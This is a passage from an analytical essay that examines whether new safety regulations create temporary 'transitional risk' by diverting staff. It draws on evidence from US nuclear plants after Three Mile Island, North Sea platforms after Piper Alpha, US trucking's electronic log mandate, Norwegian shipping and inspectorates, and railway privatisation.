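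Some companies gave figures for the burden. One estimated that a week-long team inspection cost $100,000 in salaries. Two said that each visiting inspector tied up about three key employees. Another had received seven team inspections in eight months. A company with several sites had ten to twenty people at each just to handle regulatory matters. In six months, another company's training staff went through two INPO visits, two NRC inspections, an NRC examination of the company's operators and a change to its operator retraining programme.

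In a few cases, compliance work also interfered with safety work. Middle managers at one plant said that the company's own investigation of an incident suffered because so many people were busy helping a special NRC inspection team. Their senior managers disagreed, but Davis told the commissioners that, on balance, he believed the middle managers. At another plant, a special inspection team arrived before the staff had stabilized the reactor. Many companies also said that NRC reporting rules could slow their response to an emergency because a key person had to stay on the phone in the control room. The rules had never slowed the response to a real event, although one company said they would have caused a problem in a simulator drill.

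Operator examinations come closest to the textbook pattern of transitional risk. Many companies said that the NRC's new programme for re-examining operators was a definite improvement, because one course now prepared people both to pass the exam and to run the plant. The old programme had required separate training for each. But the NRC kept revising the guidance at short notice, sometimes just before an exam, which caused operators and trainers considerable stress. These difficulties should have eased once the NRC stopped changing the guidance. Nobody reported that operators had made more mistakes in the meantime.

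The overall complaint clearly hadn't gone away. Lee called the results of the two surveys "remarkably similar", although he had an interest in saying so because he was arguing for deeper reform at the NRC. The causes had partly changed. In 1981 companies were mainly worried about the large number of requirements introduced after the accident. By 1989 they were also objecting to inspections and ratings that the NRC had made tougher since 1985, and to informal requests that in practice they had to treat as orders. Two companies said that the NRC had shown restraint after the first survey but that this restraint had since essentially disappeared. This suggests that the pressure eased for a time and then returned with new demands.

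A series of temporary effects can look permanent. Suppose that a new rule initially takes up 10% of safety staff's time, and that this share falls as in the earlier illustrative model, to about 37% of its initial level after six months. If no other rule follows, the share is close to zero after two years. If a similar rule arrives every six months, the total share eventually swings between about 6% and 16%. The benefits of the rules accumulate too, so total risk might still fall, but a survey taken at any point would find people complaining about the workload.

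Other explanations fit just as well. Companies may have been describing a permanent burden, or they may complain about their regulator whatever it does. Murley half suggested the latter when he told the commissioners that the NRC always heard criticism. Two surveys eight years apart can't show which explanation is right. A yearly count of hours spent on new requirements would have been far more useful.

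Carr (1990), a letter from the NRC's chairman, describes two other parts of the project: a voluntary questionnaire to all nuclear utilities about the time their managers spent on inspections and audits, and a survey of the NRC's own staff on how they thought licensing and inspection affected the plants. The questionnaire came closest to measuring diversion, but it covered only managers, and because it was sent out once, it could show how much time they spent but not whether that amount was rising or falling. The staff survey was a sensible check on the utilities' account because NRC staff did not have to pay for compliance, although they did have their own work to defend.

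This time, the NRC decided to consider the cumulative effect of its generic requirements, schedule inspections better and train its inspectors. *Improvement in the NRC regulatory programs* reports that the agency introduced measures in all three areas over the following two years. Lee was unimpressed. He thought the word "managing", used in one document about the cumulative effect, implied that the burden was justified and only needed better organisation. He wanted the NRC to rank every proposal against all the other outstanding issues, so that a small improvement would not take engineers away from a larger one.

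### Did reactors become less safe?

Murley told the commissioners in 1990 that the record on accident precursors had improved steadily since about 1985. A precursor is an event that goes part of the way towards a serious accident, such as the failure of one cooling system while the backup still works. The industry's own performance indicators had also improved. NRC staff believed that the requirements of the early 1980s had made plants much safer, although some had been excessive. Even Lee agreed that safety had improved over the decade, though he thought the industry deserved part of the credit.

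The improvement makes it hard to argue that the post-accident rules did lasting net harm. It is much weaker evidence on whether risk rose temporarily, because requirements were arriving fastest in 1980 and 1981, and risk could have risen then and fallen again before the improvement that Murley described. Some of the improvement may also have come from plants being shut down. Nine were shut down at one time in 1986 and 1987 because the NRC considered their performance too poor, and removing the worst plants improves the average even if no other plant changes.

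Serious accidents are too rare to show whether the new rules raised risk. By 1985 American utilities had accumulated about 870 years of reactor operation. If Three Mile Island counts as one serious accident in that time, the expected number for the 86 plants operating in 1985 was about 0.2 over two years. If the new rules had doubled the risk, the expected number would have been 0.4, and there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of no accident.

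A proper test would therefore need yearly counts of precursors and unplanned shutdowns that begin before 1979. Even these counts would be hard to interpret. In the 1989 interviews, several companies complained that the NRC required so many equipment tests that the tests could cause a reactor to shut down, so more shutdowns might partly reflect more testing. The rules also applied to the whole industry, so there is no obvious comparison group. The best substitute might be to compare plants that had to make many changes with plants that had to make few, but the oldest plants probably needed the most changes and may have had more trouble anyway.

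The most serious precursor that Murley described happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in June 1985. The plant lost all its feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor through the steam generators, and both generators boiled dry within about 13 minutes. Operators restored the supply, but Murley thought they had probably been within half an hour of exposing the core. He recalled his dismay that this could happen six years after Three Mile Island, even though the NRC had made the industry spend billions of dollars on improvements.

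In Murley's account, NRC staff already knew that the plant was poorly run and maintained. They also knew that its backup feedwater system had a weak design, and had been discussing how to improve it for years, which suggests that distraction was not to blame. The NRC responded by looking more closely at how companies managed their plants, and this led to the tougher inspections that utilities were complaining about by 1989.

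### Safety fixes that waited for years

The weak feedwater system at Davis-Besse illustrates the opposite criticism of the NRC, that it was too slow. GAO's *Power Plant Safety* counted 163 safety issues affecting several plants that the NRC had not resolved, including 32 that the NRC considered a significant risk to the public. In fiscal years 1985 and 1986, the NRC identified 41 new issues and resolved only 32, so the backlog grew. NRC inspectors also recorded 12,170 violations at plants between 1981 and 1986, although the NRC put only about 4% of them in the more serious categories.

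Even when the NRC resolved an issue, plants did not always make the change. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by POGO, a campaigning group that investigates government, counted 76 high-priority improvements that at least one plant had still not made. At least 62 plants were missing one or more of them. The NRC had officially resolved some of these issues as early as 1978. One concerned the emergency sump, part of the system that recirculates water to cool the core after an accident. According to POGO, this problem came up four more times in the eleven years after the NRC declared it resolved. Under the definition used here, the transition period for some of these improvements had lasted 18 years by 1996 and still wasn't over.

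This history weakens the case for giving companies more time, which would have helped if the main danger after 1979 was that all the changes came at once. A plant that waits eighteen years for a repair carries the original hazard throughout, which is likely to do more harm than a few months of overworked engineers. The backfit rule could add to such delays, because an improvement had to pass an analysis before the NRC could require it.

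The two criticisms can both be true. In his letter, Lee blamed much of the backlog on the NRC's habit of treating every issue as a priority, which left too few people working on the important ones to finish them. If he was right, the overload and the unfinished repairs had the same cause. Lee was speaking for the companies that had not made the repairs, so his explanation was convenient for them, but a long list of demands with no order of importance would produce both problems.

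The disagreement continued after the reforms. When the cumulative effects of regulation were under discussion again in 2013, Lochbaum (2013), a critic of the nuclear industry, responded in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* by citing a 1997 GAO report that had called for more effective NRC action to prevent problem plants. Lochbaum wrote that the agency still had the same problems nearly 16 years later.

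## North Sea oil platforms after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore safety rules of 1992 are easier to study than the American nuclear requirements, because the transition had fixed dates and the regulator evaluated it while it was under way. The rules followed the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform on 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, traces the disaster to poor communication between shifts, so that workers used equipment that others had not finished maintaining. Gas escaped and exploded, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the fire.

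Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted them all. He thought detailed rules had encouraged companies to follow them instead of looking for hazards on their own platforms. He therefore wanted each company to submit a safety case for every installation. He also wanted offshore safety regulation to move from the Department of Energy, which licensed oil production as well, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator.

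The safety case regulations, made in November 1992, came into force on 31 May 1993. A safety case had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that the company had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. Companies had until 30 November 1993 to submit a case for each existing platform or drilling rig, and HSE received all 216 by then. HSE had two years from that deadline to assess them. After 30 November 1995, operating an installation without an accepted case would be illegal.

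Britain had phased in an earlier set of offshore rules much more slowly. The drilling rig Sea Gem sank in 1965, killing 13 people, and Parliament responded with a law in 1971. Regulators took until 1980 to finish writing the detailed requirements. The rules on controlling wells came last, after some of the largest platforms had started production.

### Paperwork first, repairs later

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) combines two studies by HSE staff with three that HSE commissioned from Aberdeen University, partly to encourage people to answer frankly. In one of the Aberdeen studies, researchers asked companies what they had spent and scaled the answers up to the whole industry. They estimated that the regulations would cost £1,189–1,355 million by the end of 1995, close to the bottom of HSE's forecast.

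The yearly breakdown is more useful for this question than the total. The table below covers 16 oil and gas companies and three drilling companies. It leaves out about £57 million of other costs, such as training. The survey took place in early 1995, so the last column is partly a forecast.

| Spending, £ million | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases for existing installations | 30.3 | 41.3 | 21.6 | 8.9 |
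| Safety cases for new installations and later changes | 1.3 | 5.9 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| Physical improvements | 22.2 | 199.7 | 283.0 | 274.7 |

Spending on safety cases for existing installations followed the pattern expected of a transition, peaking in 1993, when the cases were due, and falling by almost four-fifths in two years. Total spending on safety cases only halved, because new platforms needed them too, and by 1995 companies were spending more on those and on later changes than on the cases for existing installations. Spending on physical improvements, such as shelters where workers could survive a fire, peaked a year later than spending on safety cases.

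In the earlier illustrative model, the constant τ sets how fast diversion fades. If spending on existing installations fell exponentially after 1993, τ would be about 16 months instead of six. With the other starting values unchanged, risk would take about 13 months to return to its old level, instead of seven. These estimates are rough because spending is a poor measure of staff time. Some of the money went to consultants, who may have reduced the workload of the companies' own engineers.

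The survey largely missed the cost most relevant to diversion, the time of managers and senior executives. Only six oil companies included it, and the researchers thought about £100 million of management costs might be missing across the industry. Nobody seems to have recorded what those managers would otherwise have been doing.

It's also hard to say when the transition began. The 19 companies spent £878 million on safety between 1988 and 1992, before the regulations took effect. More than half of this went on emergency shutdown valves, which a separate 1989 regulation required. Companies also knew from Cullen's report that safety cases were coming, and according to the table they spent £30 million on cases for existing installations in 1992. Any "before" measurement from 1991 or 1992 would therefore come from an industry that was already changing.

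### What managers and workers said

For the second Aberdeen study, researchers interviewed 78 managers at 25 companies between February and April 1995. Twenty-one had to submit safety cases, and the other four were contractors. Most managers supported the regulations. They said writing a safety case had drawn attention to the largest risks and helped them decide where to spend money. One said it had forced the company to go back to first principles.

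Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten others named the Cullen report as the main influence. Some managers thought the shock of Piper Alpha had more effect than either.

The managers also had complaints, several of them similar to those American utilities made in 1981. They found the process too bureaucratic and inflexible, especially for smaller companies. Several new laws were arriving at once, including rules on fires and emergency response in 1995 and general workplace rules that the government was extending offshore. Platform supervisors felt the strain most because they had to oversee and document the new procedures. They were probably also the people best placed to notice a worker skipping a step.

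Drilling companies thought they were wasting time on rules written for big production platforms. One manager resented having to produce separate safety cases for rigs with the same design.

Most companies contracted out the quantitative risk assessment, in which specialists estimate how often fires, collisions and other accidents will happen and how many people they will kill. They did so mainly because they lacked the expertise or the staff. Contracting out reduces diversion, but the consultants take much of what they learn with them when they leave. By 1995 many companies had started to do more of the assessment themselves, partly so that the specialists would still be there to answer later questions.

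The overall verdict was much more favourable than in the American survey of 1981. The Aberdeen researchers found little evidence that companies saw the British regulations as merely a burden. One possible reason is that the British companies had a single main task with a known deadline, while the American utilities' requirements kept changing. But the British interviews took place more than a year after the busiest period for writing safety cases, and the managers may have remembered it as easier than it was.

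The sample probably also made the verdict more favourable. Three small companies had too little management time to take part, so the researchers couldn't get full evidence from small companies. If diversion caused trouble anywhere, those three were among the most likely to have had it.

In the third Aberdeen study, 1,102 offshore workers filled in questionnaires, most of them at heliports while waiting for flights to their installations. When asked how they felt about their safety now that every installation needed an accepted safety case, 72% said they were more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks, while eight people, less than 1%, said they were less confident. More than 80% thought managers and workers paid more attention to safety than before 1988, although they had noticed less change in the past year.

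Some of this confidence rested on a misunderstanding. Almost a quarter of the workers thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it. Few of them had helped prepare one.

The workers' complaints are the closest thing to evidence of diversion. Many said that recent staff cuts, and the extra workload that followed, had made them feel less safe. The researchers did not blame the regulations for the cuts, but suggested that the extra procedures, monitoring and documents might have added to the workload. If so, the regulations made a problem with another cause somewhat worse. The survey can't show how much worse, or whether anyone was hurt as a result.

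### The regulator's own rush

HSE had a large backlog as well. Its Offshore Safety Division's top priority was to assess the cases by the deadline, but it also had to inspect the platforms. By the end of March 1995, 16 months after companies had submitted their cases, HSE had accepted only 89. *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996), an article by an HSE official, gives a total of 225 by the deadline eight months later. HSE's pace must therefore have tripled, from fewer than six acceptances a month to 17.

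HSE did not refuse any of the cases. According to Baily, companies did not have time to finish every improvement by the deadline, so HSE accepted many cases based on promises to finish the work later. Some companies still had to improve their risk analysis as well as their equipment. Although the legal deadline was met, some of the hazards remained, so under the definition used here, the transition period for those installations continued after November 1995.

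A stricter regulator could have shut down every platform with unfinished work. That would have removed the danger on board, but at great cost, and HSE would have needed to be sure that the unfinished work justified a shutdown. HSE instead accepted companies' promises to finish the work, which let production continue but left its inspectors to check whether the companies did so.

HSE's assessors did find real problems. By the end of March 1995 they had sent companies 13 top-level objections that had to be resolved before HSE would accept a case, and 575 second-level objections that might prevent acceptance. In response to such objections, one company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to add heat protection to the route to some lifeboats. A third withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig in British waters.

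HSE analysed how companies responded to its objections in a limited number of safety cases. It found that only about 10% of the objections had led to a tangible safety improvement. About 45% had led the company to clarify its argument, and another 45% to supply more information. Most objections therefore changed the documents but not the platforms. HSE replied that companies had found and fixed problems before submitting their cases because they expected scrutiny. This is plausible, but HSE admitted that the effect was hard to measure.

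Offshore enforcement increased even though inspectors also had safety cases to assess. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, HSE issued no offshore improvement notices, which order a company to put something right, in the year to March 1992, then 19, 22 and 34 in the next three years. By March 1995 only one installation had received such a notice because of its safety case, so most of the rest presumably came from ordinary inspections. The increase suggests that assessment had not taken inspectors away from the platforms, although they may also have been finding more breaches on each visit. A count of inspection days would be better evidence.

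### Modelled deaths and recorded injuries

The evaluation's most impressive-sounding figure is a 70% fall in expected deaths, from four a year to 1.19. It comes from 13 safety cases that had enough data for HSE staff to compare the risk before and after the company's planned improvements. Three old production platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. All three had started up by 1978, before Britain finished its earlier set of rules.

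These numbers came from the companies' own models, and the lower one was based on the assumption that they would complete all the planned work. HSE also noted that some of the changes on the old platforms were due to commercial plans. Its evaluation described the 70% as a potential reduction with several causes. A year later, Baily made the much stronger claim that the evaluation had estimated that risk "had been reduced by about 70% through the safety case regime".

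The higher figure may also have been an overestimate. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, the figure implies about 50 deaths a year across the whole industry. Hansard (1999) lists 57 deaths in British oil and gas extraction, including onshore sites, in the ten years to March 1996. Adding the 167 people who died on Piper Alpha brings the average to about 22 a year. Either the 13 installations were unusually dangerous or the models overestimated the risk.

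Even a perfect model of this kind couldn't detect transitional risk, because it compares a platform before the work with the same platform afterwards. It leaves out the months in between, when engineers were busy with the safety case and contractors were welding new equipment into place.

Recorded injuries do cover those months. The table below uses years that run from April to March.

| Year | Deaths | Major injuries | Stage of the safety case rules |
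|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 12 | 95 | Cullen reports |
| 1991–92 | 13 | 88 | Companies prepare |
| 1992–93 | 5 | 82 | Ministers make the regulations |
| 1993–94 | 1 | 58 | Rules in force, cases due |
| 1994–95 | 1 | 42 | HSE assesses cases |
| 1995–96 | 5 | 45 | Deadline for acceptance |

Companies' spending on safety cases peaked in 1993, so if diversion had caused a large rise in ordinary injuries, it should have appeared in 1993–94. Major injuries instead fell from 82 to 58 that year, and to 42 the next. This is the best evidence from the North Sea against the strong form of the claim.

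But the evidence is limited, partly because Hansard gives the number of injuries without the number of workers, and companies were cutting staff on some installations at the time. The workforce would have had to halve in two years to explain the whole fall, which seems unlikely, but a smaller cut could explain part of it. A temporary 10% rise in risk would also be hard to see, because in an industry that expects 80 major injuries a year, chance alone often moves the total up or down by about nine. No one can know how far injuries would have fallen without the rules.

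Injury counts are also a poor measure of explosion risk, because most major injuries offshore have nothing to do with a disaster like Piper Alpha. The engineers who wrote safety cases mostly worked onshore. If they had postponed a study of a corroded pipe in 1993, it might have led to a gas leak several years later.

Fitting new equipment could also have been dangerous, because it puts more people and more welding on a working platform, but it is unlikely to explain much of the rise in major injuries from 75 in 1989–90 to 95 the following year. Spending on post-Piper safety measures by the companies in the Aberdeen survey did peak in 1990, at £392 million. But those companies were again spending heavily on physical improvements in 1994, when injuries were close to their lowest level.

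### Leaks of oil and gas

Leaks would be a better measure, since a leak is the first step towards a fire or explosion. But HSE's database of leaks begins on 1 October 1992, only weeks before ministers made the regulations. HSE did not issue guidance on reporting leaks until August 1993 (Bruce, 1995), and in 1996 it had to clarify how large a leak had to be before companies should report it. Companies were therefore learning how to report leaks during the first years of data, while also learning how to write safety cases, and there is almost no earlier record to compare those years with.

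The total number of leaks can be misleading. According to HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2*, major leaks fell from 13 in 1997–98 to four in 2001–02, and significant leaks fell from 139 to 109. The total still rose because minor leaks nearly doubled, from 66 to 128. One likely explanation is that companies had become more willing to report small leaks.

Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, analyse leaks from 1995 to 2011. Their regression estimates leaks per installation, controlling for the installation's type, age, location and water depth. They find that leaks fell by 3.2% a year on average, which they take as a sign that the safety case rules worked.

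The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. When Acheampong and colleagues estimate each year separately, leaks per installation stay close to their 1995 level until 2004. The decline begins around 2005 and is clearest in 2008 and 2009, more than a decade after the deadline for acceptance. The downward trend also stops being statistically significant once they add the oil price to the model. The paper gives the total fall as 21%, but this appears to misread 0.21 fewer leaks as a percentage. A fall of 3.2% a year for 16 years would be about 41%.

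The study can't show whether risk rose during the transition, because its data start in the transition's last year. If leaks had been unusually common in 1993 and had returned to normal by 1995, the regression would give the same result. The study does suggest that the rules had little effect on leaks in the nine years after the deadline, unless better reporting hid an improvement.

HSE's later work on leaks and maintenance may explain the decline better. While trying to reduce leaks between 2000 and 2004, its inspectors became concerned about the condition of the platforms. According to Paterson, they then checked about 100 installations and reported in 2007 that many companies struggled to keep track of equipment that was faulty or overdue for maintenance. HSE blamed weak auditing, the declining influence of engineers within companies and managers who did not understand the risks of running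 with damaged safety equipment. These problems arose long after safety cases had become routine, so they were not transitional risk. They also mean that a platform could have an accepted safety case and still be in poor repair. Baily had warned in 1996 that this could happen, because onshore teams and consultants had written documents that offshore workers found hard to relate to their jobs.

Some of the paperwork also persisted. HSE replaced the 1992 regulations in 2005, partly because more and more people thought they were too bureaucratic. Companies had been resubmitting each safety case every three years, with less benefit each time, and the new regulations required a thorough review every five years instead.

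Researchers could still check whether accidents temporarily became more common before the submission deadline of November 1993. HSE's *Accident statistics for offshore units on the UK Continental Shelf 1990-2007* comes with spreadsheets that describe individual accidents on fixed and floating installations, which researchers could count month by month. As with the American nuclear rules, there is no unaffected group for comparison. But some companies had many safety cases to write and few staff to write them. If diverting staff to this work was dangerous, those companies' installations should have had the worst accident records that year.

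### Safety cases in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria introduced a similar system after an explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in September 1998 killed two workers and cut off most of the state's gas for about two weeks. The new rules took effect in July 2000 and covered onshore sites such as refineries and chemical plants. Existing sites had about two years to produce a satisfactory safety case and obtain a licence, slightly less than the 30 months between the British rules taking effect and their final deadline. The royal commission on Longford had criticised Esso's safety manuals as repetitive and hard to understand, the same weakness that Baily saw in many North Sea safety cases. Other Australian states introduced comparable rules at different times. If they recorded leaks and smaller accidents in the same way, their plants could provide the comparison group that the North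 Sea lacks.

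## Transport: electronic logs in US trucks, and safety management rules at sea

Unlike the nuclear and offshore cases, American trucking has a comparison group. US rules limit how many hours truck drivers may work, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, nearly all drivers had to use an electronic logging device, which takes data from the truck's engine and is much harder to cheat. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

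Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. Most smaller companies waited, and by mid-September 2017 only 15% of those with 5 to 99 trucks had started to adopt the devices, according to *Effects of the ELD Mandate* (2020), a blog post by Spot Inc.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, used this difference to test the rule. They compared smaller companies with eight large ones that already had the devices, using four million roadside inspections and every crash serious enough for the federal records between January 2017 and September 2018. Both groups used the same roads in the same weather, so a harsh winter should have affected both. Because inspectors stop trucks every day, the researchers had weekly figures and could detect a rise that lasted only a few months.

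The mandate was also phased in, with light enforcement until 31 March 2018 and heavier penalties for drivers without a device from 1 April.

### Fewer hours violations, more speeding

Drivers obeyed the limits on their hours much better as enforcement began and then tightened. Supply Chain Dive reported that 6% of inspections found an hours violation before the mandate, 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement. Independent owner-operators, who mostly drive their own single truck, started from a worse position. In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, Scott and colleagues put their rate of intentional violations at 10.6% before the mandate, 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement.

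Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, however, increased. Inspectors recorded an average of 248 a week by owner-operators in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 a week in the same months of 2018, an increase of 43%. The increase was 19% for companies with two to six trucks and 6.5% for the large companies. The University of Arkansas summary puts the increase for single-truck companies at 26%, presumably because that figure adjusts for changes that also affected the comparison group.

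The result for crashes is less clear. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports that average weekly crashes rose between 2017 and 2018 by 11.6% for owner-operators and by 9% for companies with two to 20 trucks. Crashes at large companies fell slightly, but the drop could easily be chance. Some of the increase could have come from busier roads or new companies, so Scott and colleagues allowed for freight volumes, the number of registered companies and the number of inspections. They concluded that small companies' crashes had not fallen relative to those of large companies, and "may have increased". Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019), which covered an earlier version of the research, described no measurable effect on accidents.

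These crash figures compare one year with the next, so they are little help in finding a temporary rise. The only account of crashes in each enforcement period seems to be Spot Inc's, and it is inconsistent. In one place, it says crashes rose under light enforcement and then fell below their starting level, which is the pattern expected from transitional risk. In another, it says crash rates increased significantly for companies of every size under strict enforcement, which would suggest a more lasting problem. Even the first version would need checking, because light enforcement ran from mid-December to the end of March, when road conditions are worst.

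### A different mechanism

The extra speeding came from drivers who used to exceed the hours limit. The logs had cut their working time, and most of them earn more the more they deliver. Scott told FreightWaves (*Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*) that they "had to try to work faster". Criminologists call this offence displacement. It resembles the earlier mechanism, in which effort moves to what the regulator checks, but here the rule also gave people a new reason to take risks. The diversion of safety staff played no part, since an owner-operator has no safety department and an automatic log probably means less paperwork than a handwritten one.

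The exchange may have been bad for safety. According to the University of Arkansas summary, earlier research had found only a limited link between fatal truck crashes and tiredness, and a much stronger one with unsafe driving.

The extra speeding may not fade as drivers get used to the rule, because their pay still depends on deliveries. The pressure could ease if customers loaded trucks faster or paid more per trip. Large companies can leave an empty trailer at a warehouse and pick up a full one, while small companies often have to wait for workers to load their only trailer. Scott and colleagues suggested making the hours rules more flexible to reduce the effect of such delays. Their data end five months into strict enforcement, too soon to show whether drivers had adjusted. Companies that already had an older type of automatic recorder could also keep it until December 2019, so part of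 the industry was still in transition when the data ended.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A strong freight market might tempt a person with one truck to take risks that a company with thousands would forbid. Violation counts also depend on what inspectors look for, which may have changed once hours were easier to check. Lockridge (2018), in *ELD Mandate*, reported analysts' view that temporary exemptions and uneven enforcement made the rule's full effect impossible to judge that February. Still, the comparison supports the claim that a safety rule can quickly increase a danger it does not cover, and it is much stronger evidence for this than the nuclear industry's complaints. The evidence that unsafe driving increased is fairly convincing, but any increase in crashes is unproven.

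Trucks with engines made before 2000 are exempt from the electronic log mandate, which gives owners a reason to keep old trucks running. When the research was published, it was unclear whether many had done so.

### Paperwork on the bridge

The evidence from shipping covers a much longer period, and there compliance work does compete with safety work. The International Safety Management Code requires every shipowner to set up a safety management system, with written procedures and clear lines of responsibility. Work on the code sped up after disasters in which managers' mistakes played an important part, such as the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in 1987. Norway applied the code to its passenger ships in 1995, and it became mandatory internationally in 1998.

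*One size fits all?* (Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik, 2016) tries to explain why personal injuries on passenger ships in Norwegian waters fell considerably between 2000 and 2014 while ship accidents increased. Over that period, the ships had 2,704 injuries that kept somebody off work for at least 72 hours and 938 ship accidents, mostly groundings, fires and collisions with quays or bridges. Only 281 of the injuries were connected with a ship accident.

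The researchers interviewed 19 officials from two government agencies, and 12 office staff and 16 crew members from companies that run high-speed passenger boats. Crews generally liked the procedures that made everyday work safer, such as compulsory rest periods, protective equipment and emergency drills. One man with 17 years' service remembered having no emergency training when he started. Safety managers, who often worked alone on a small budget, said the code helped them argue for money.

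Navigation was different because it needs uninterrupted attention. One company's procedures told the navigator to concentrate entirely on sailing and to avoid the phone in difficult waters. But navigators answered calls from customers and the office, found replacements for sick colleagues, replied to e-mails and filled in logs during the watch, because doing this later would have cut into their sleep. An official described captains going back and forth between navigating on the bridge and doing paperwork below. Størkersen and colleagues concluded that the code probably helped to prevent injuries, but that its paperwork disrupted navigation and could explain why ship accidents had not fallen too.

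This is the most direct form of diversion, because one person is doing compliance work and safety work at the same time. But the evidence that it caused accidents is weak. The interviewers did not ask about different types of accident, so the researchers inferred the link. The interviews covered only high-speed boats, whereas the accident figures include ferries and cruise ships. Many of the interruptions, such as customers' calls, were also unrelated to the code.

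Norwegian counties also award ferry routes to the cheapest bidder and usually fine companies whose boats run late. Crews complained about tight timetables and reduced staffing, which could lead a navigator to run aground even without any paperwork. Størkersen and colleagues treat this competition as part of the explanation, but they can't separate its effect from the code's using interviews. They also thought that automation, smaller crews and changes in reporting could hardly explain the whole difference between the two trends, though they did not test this.

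Ship accidents were higher in 2014 than in 2000, and crews were still complaining about the paperwork nearly two decades after the code reached Norwegian passenger ships. If the paperwork had done harm only during the transition, accidents should have risen in the late 1990s and then fallen back. So any harm from the code looks permanent. But a permanent harm would normally raise accidents to a new level and keep them there. These kept rising, so something must have been getting worse. It could have been the number of procedures, which every crew member interviewed thought had become excessive, or the pressure to cut costs.

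The code may also have raised risk while it was being introduced. A former captain recalled strong resistance when it arrived and said some people had quit sailing because of it. Managers thought crews had slowly got used to the paperwork. If experienced navigators left in the late 1990s, ships could have been more dangerous until their replacements had learned the routes. The published trends start too late to show this, but a researcher could check using the Norwegian Maritime Authority's ship accident data, which goes back to 1981.

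Størkersen and colleagues suggest reducing paperwork on the bridge by simplifying procedures and moving administrative work to staff on shore. Extra crew would also help, but the companies said they could not afford it.

### New inspectorates in Norway

Norway also created separate safety inspectorates for rail in 1996 and aviation in 2000. In *Safety Inspectorates and Safety Performance*, Elvik and Elvebakk (2016) tested whether accident rates changed afterwards. They had no comparison group, so they fitted a curve to the accident rate in earlier decades and extended it forwards to estimate what the risk would have been without an inspectorate.

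Aviation seems to fit the transitional pattern only through 2002, because the excess of accidents later returned. Scheduled and charter flights had five accidents in 2000, the inspectorate's first year, when the curve predicted 1.8. They had two in 2001 and none in 2002. From 2003 to 2012 they had 25, about three times the 8.1 that the curve predicts.

A more likely explanation is that the long improvement had levelled off. The curve keeps falling by about 9% a year, so by 2012 it predicts only half an accident a year. Elvik and Elvebakk wonder whether a number that low was still achievable. If the true rate had stayed at its average of about 2.5 accidents a year, any given year would have a one-in-ten chance of five or more, and at least one such year would be likely over 13 years. All the accidents after 2000 damaged only property, and no passengers died, although the earlier trend implied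 about 15 deaths.

In 2005 the government forced out the aviation inspectorate's director and told employees to move to Bodø, in the far north, or leave. Many left. There were four accidents that year and two or three in each of the next seven, so the accident figures don't show that losing experienced inspectors made flying more dangerous.

Elvik and Elvebakk report 511 railway accidents, about 40% fewer than the 869 the curve predicted. But the 511 figure appears to omit 1997 and 1998, which the prediction includes. Their yearly figures for the whole period add up to 600, about 31% fewer than predicted.

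The early years are more relevant to transitional risk. Rail accidents rose from 37 in 1997 to 59 in 2000, then fell to 35 in 2002. Whether this counts as a temporary rise depends on the baseline. There were 204 accidents in the first four years, fewer than the roughly 225 predicted by the curve. But accidents were already below the curve before the reform, at about 48 a year from 1993 to 1996, and they averaged 51 a year from 1997 to 2000. Trains also ran slightly further, so the accident rate hardly changed.

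The reform also broke up the state railway, so the effects of the break-up can't be separated from those of the new inspectorate. A train accident killed 19 people in January 2000, when relations between the inspectorate and the new track authority were uneasy. Elvik and Elvebakk do not blame the reorganisation for the accident and describe all their results as statistical associations.

### Railways after privatisation

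Other countries reorganised their railways too. In the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), Andrew Evans of Imperial College London reviewed these changes and found no evidence that they had made railways more dangerous, though only Britain, Japan and the United States had records long enough for a proper test. The changes were privatisation and economic deregulation rather than new safety rules, but such reforms also replace old routines, and governments generally strengthened safety regulation at the same time.

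After Britain began privatising its railways in 1994, all four types of accident that Evans studied were less common than the earlier trend predicted. There were 915 significant train accidents in nine years, compared with a predicted 1,146. Train collisions and derailments killed 59 people instead of the expected 40 or so, mainly because one collision, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, killed 31. With so few serious accidents, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

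Critics argued that British Rail, the former state operator, would have avoided the Ladbroke Grove accident. Evans accepts that this is plausible but points out that British Rail might have had other accidents instead. Investigations can cover only accidents that happen, so they leave out any that a reform prevents.

Britain had also expanded its Railway Inspectorate from 31 staff at the end of 1988 to 71 in March 1994, partly in anticipation of privatisation and partly because of earlier accidents. The good results may therefore be weaker evidence about reorganising a railway without extra supervision.

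### How large a rise would have shown

Evans's British comparison could miss a large temporary rise because it combines nine years. Significant accidents would have had to exceed the trend by about 108 in total to be distinguishable from chance. That is about 9% above the trend if spread evenly over the period, but 85% if it all happened in one year. The actual total was 231 below the trend, so fewer accidents in later years could have offset even a very bad first year.

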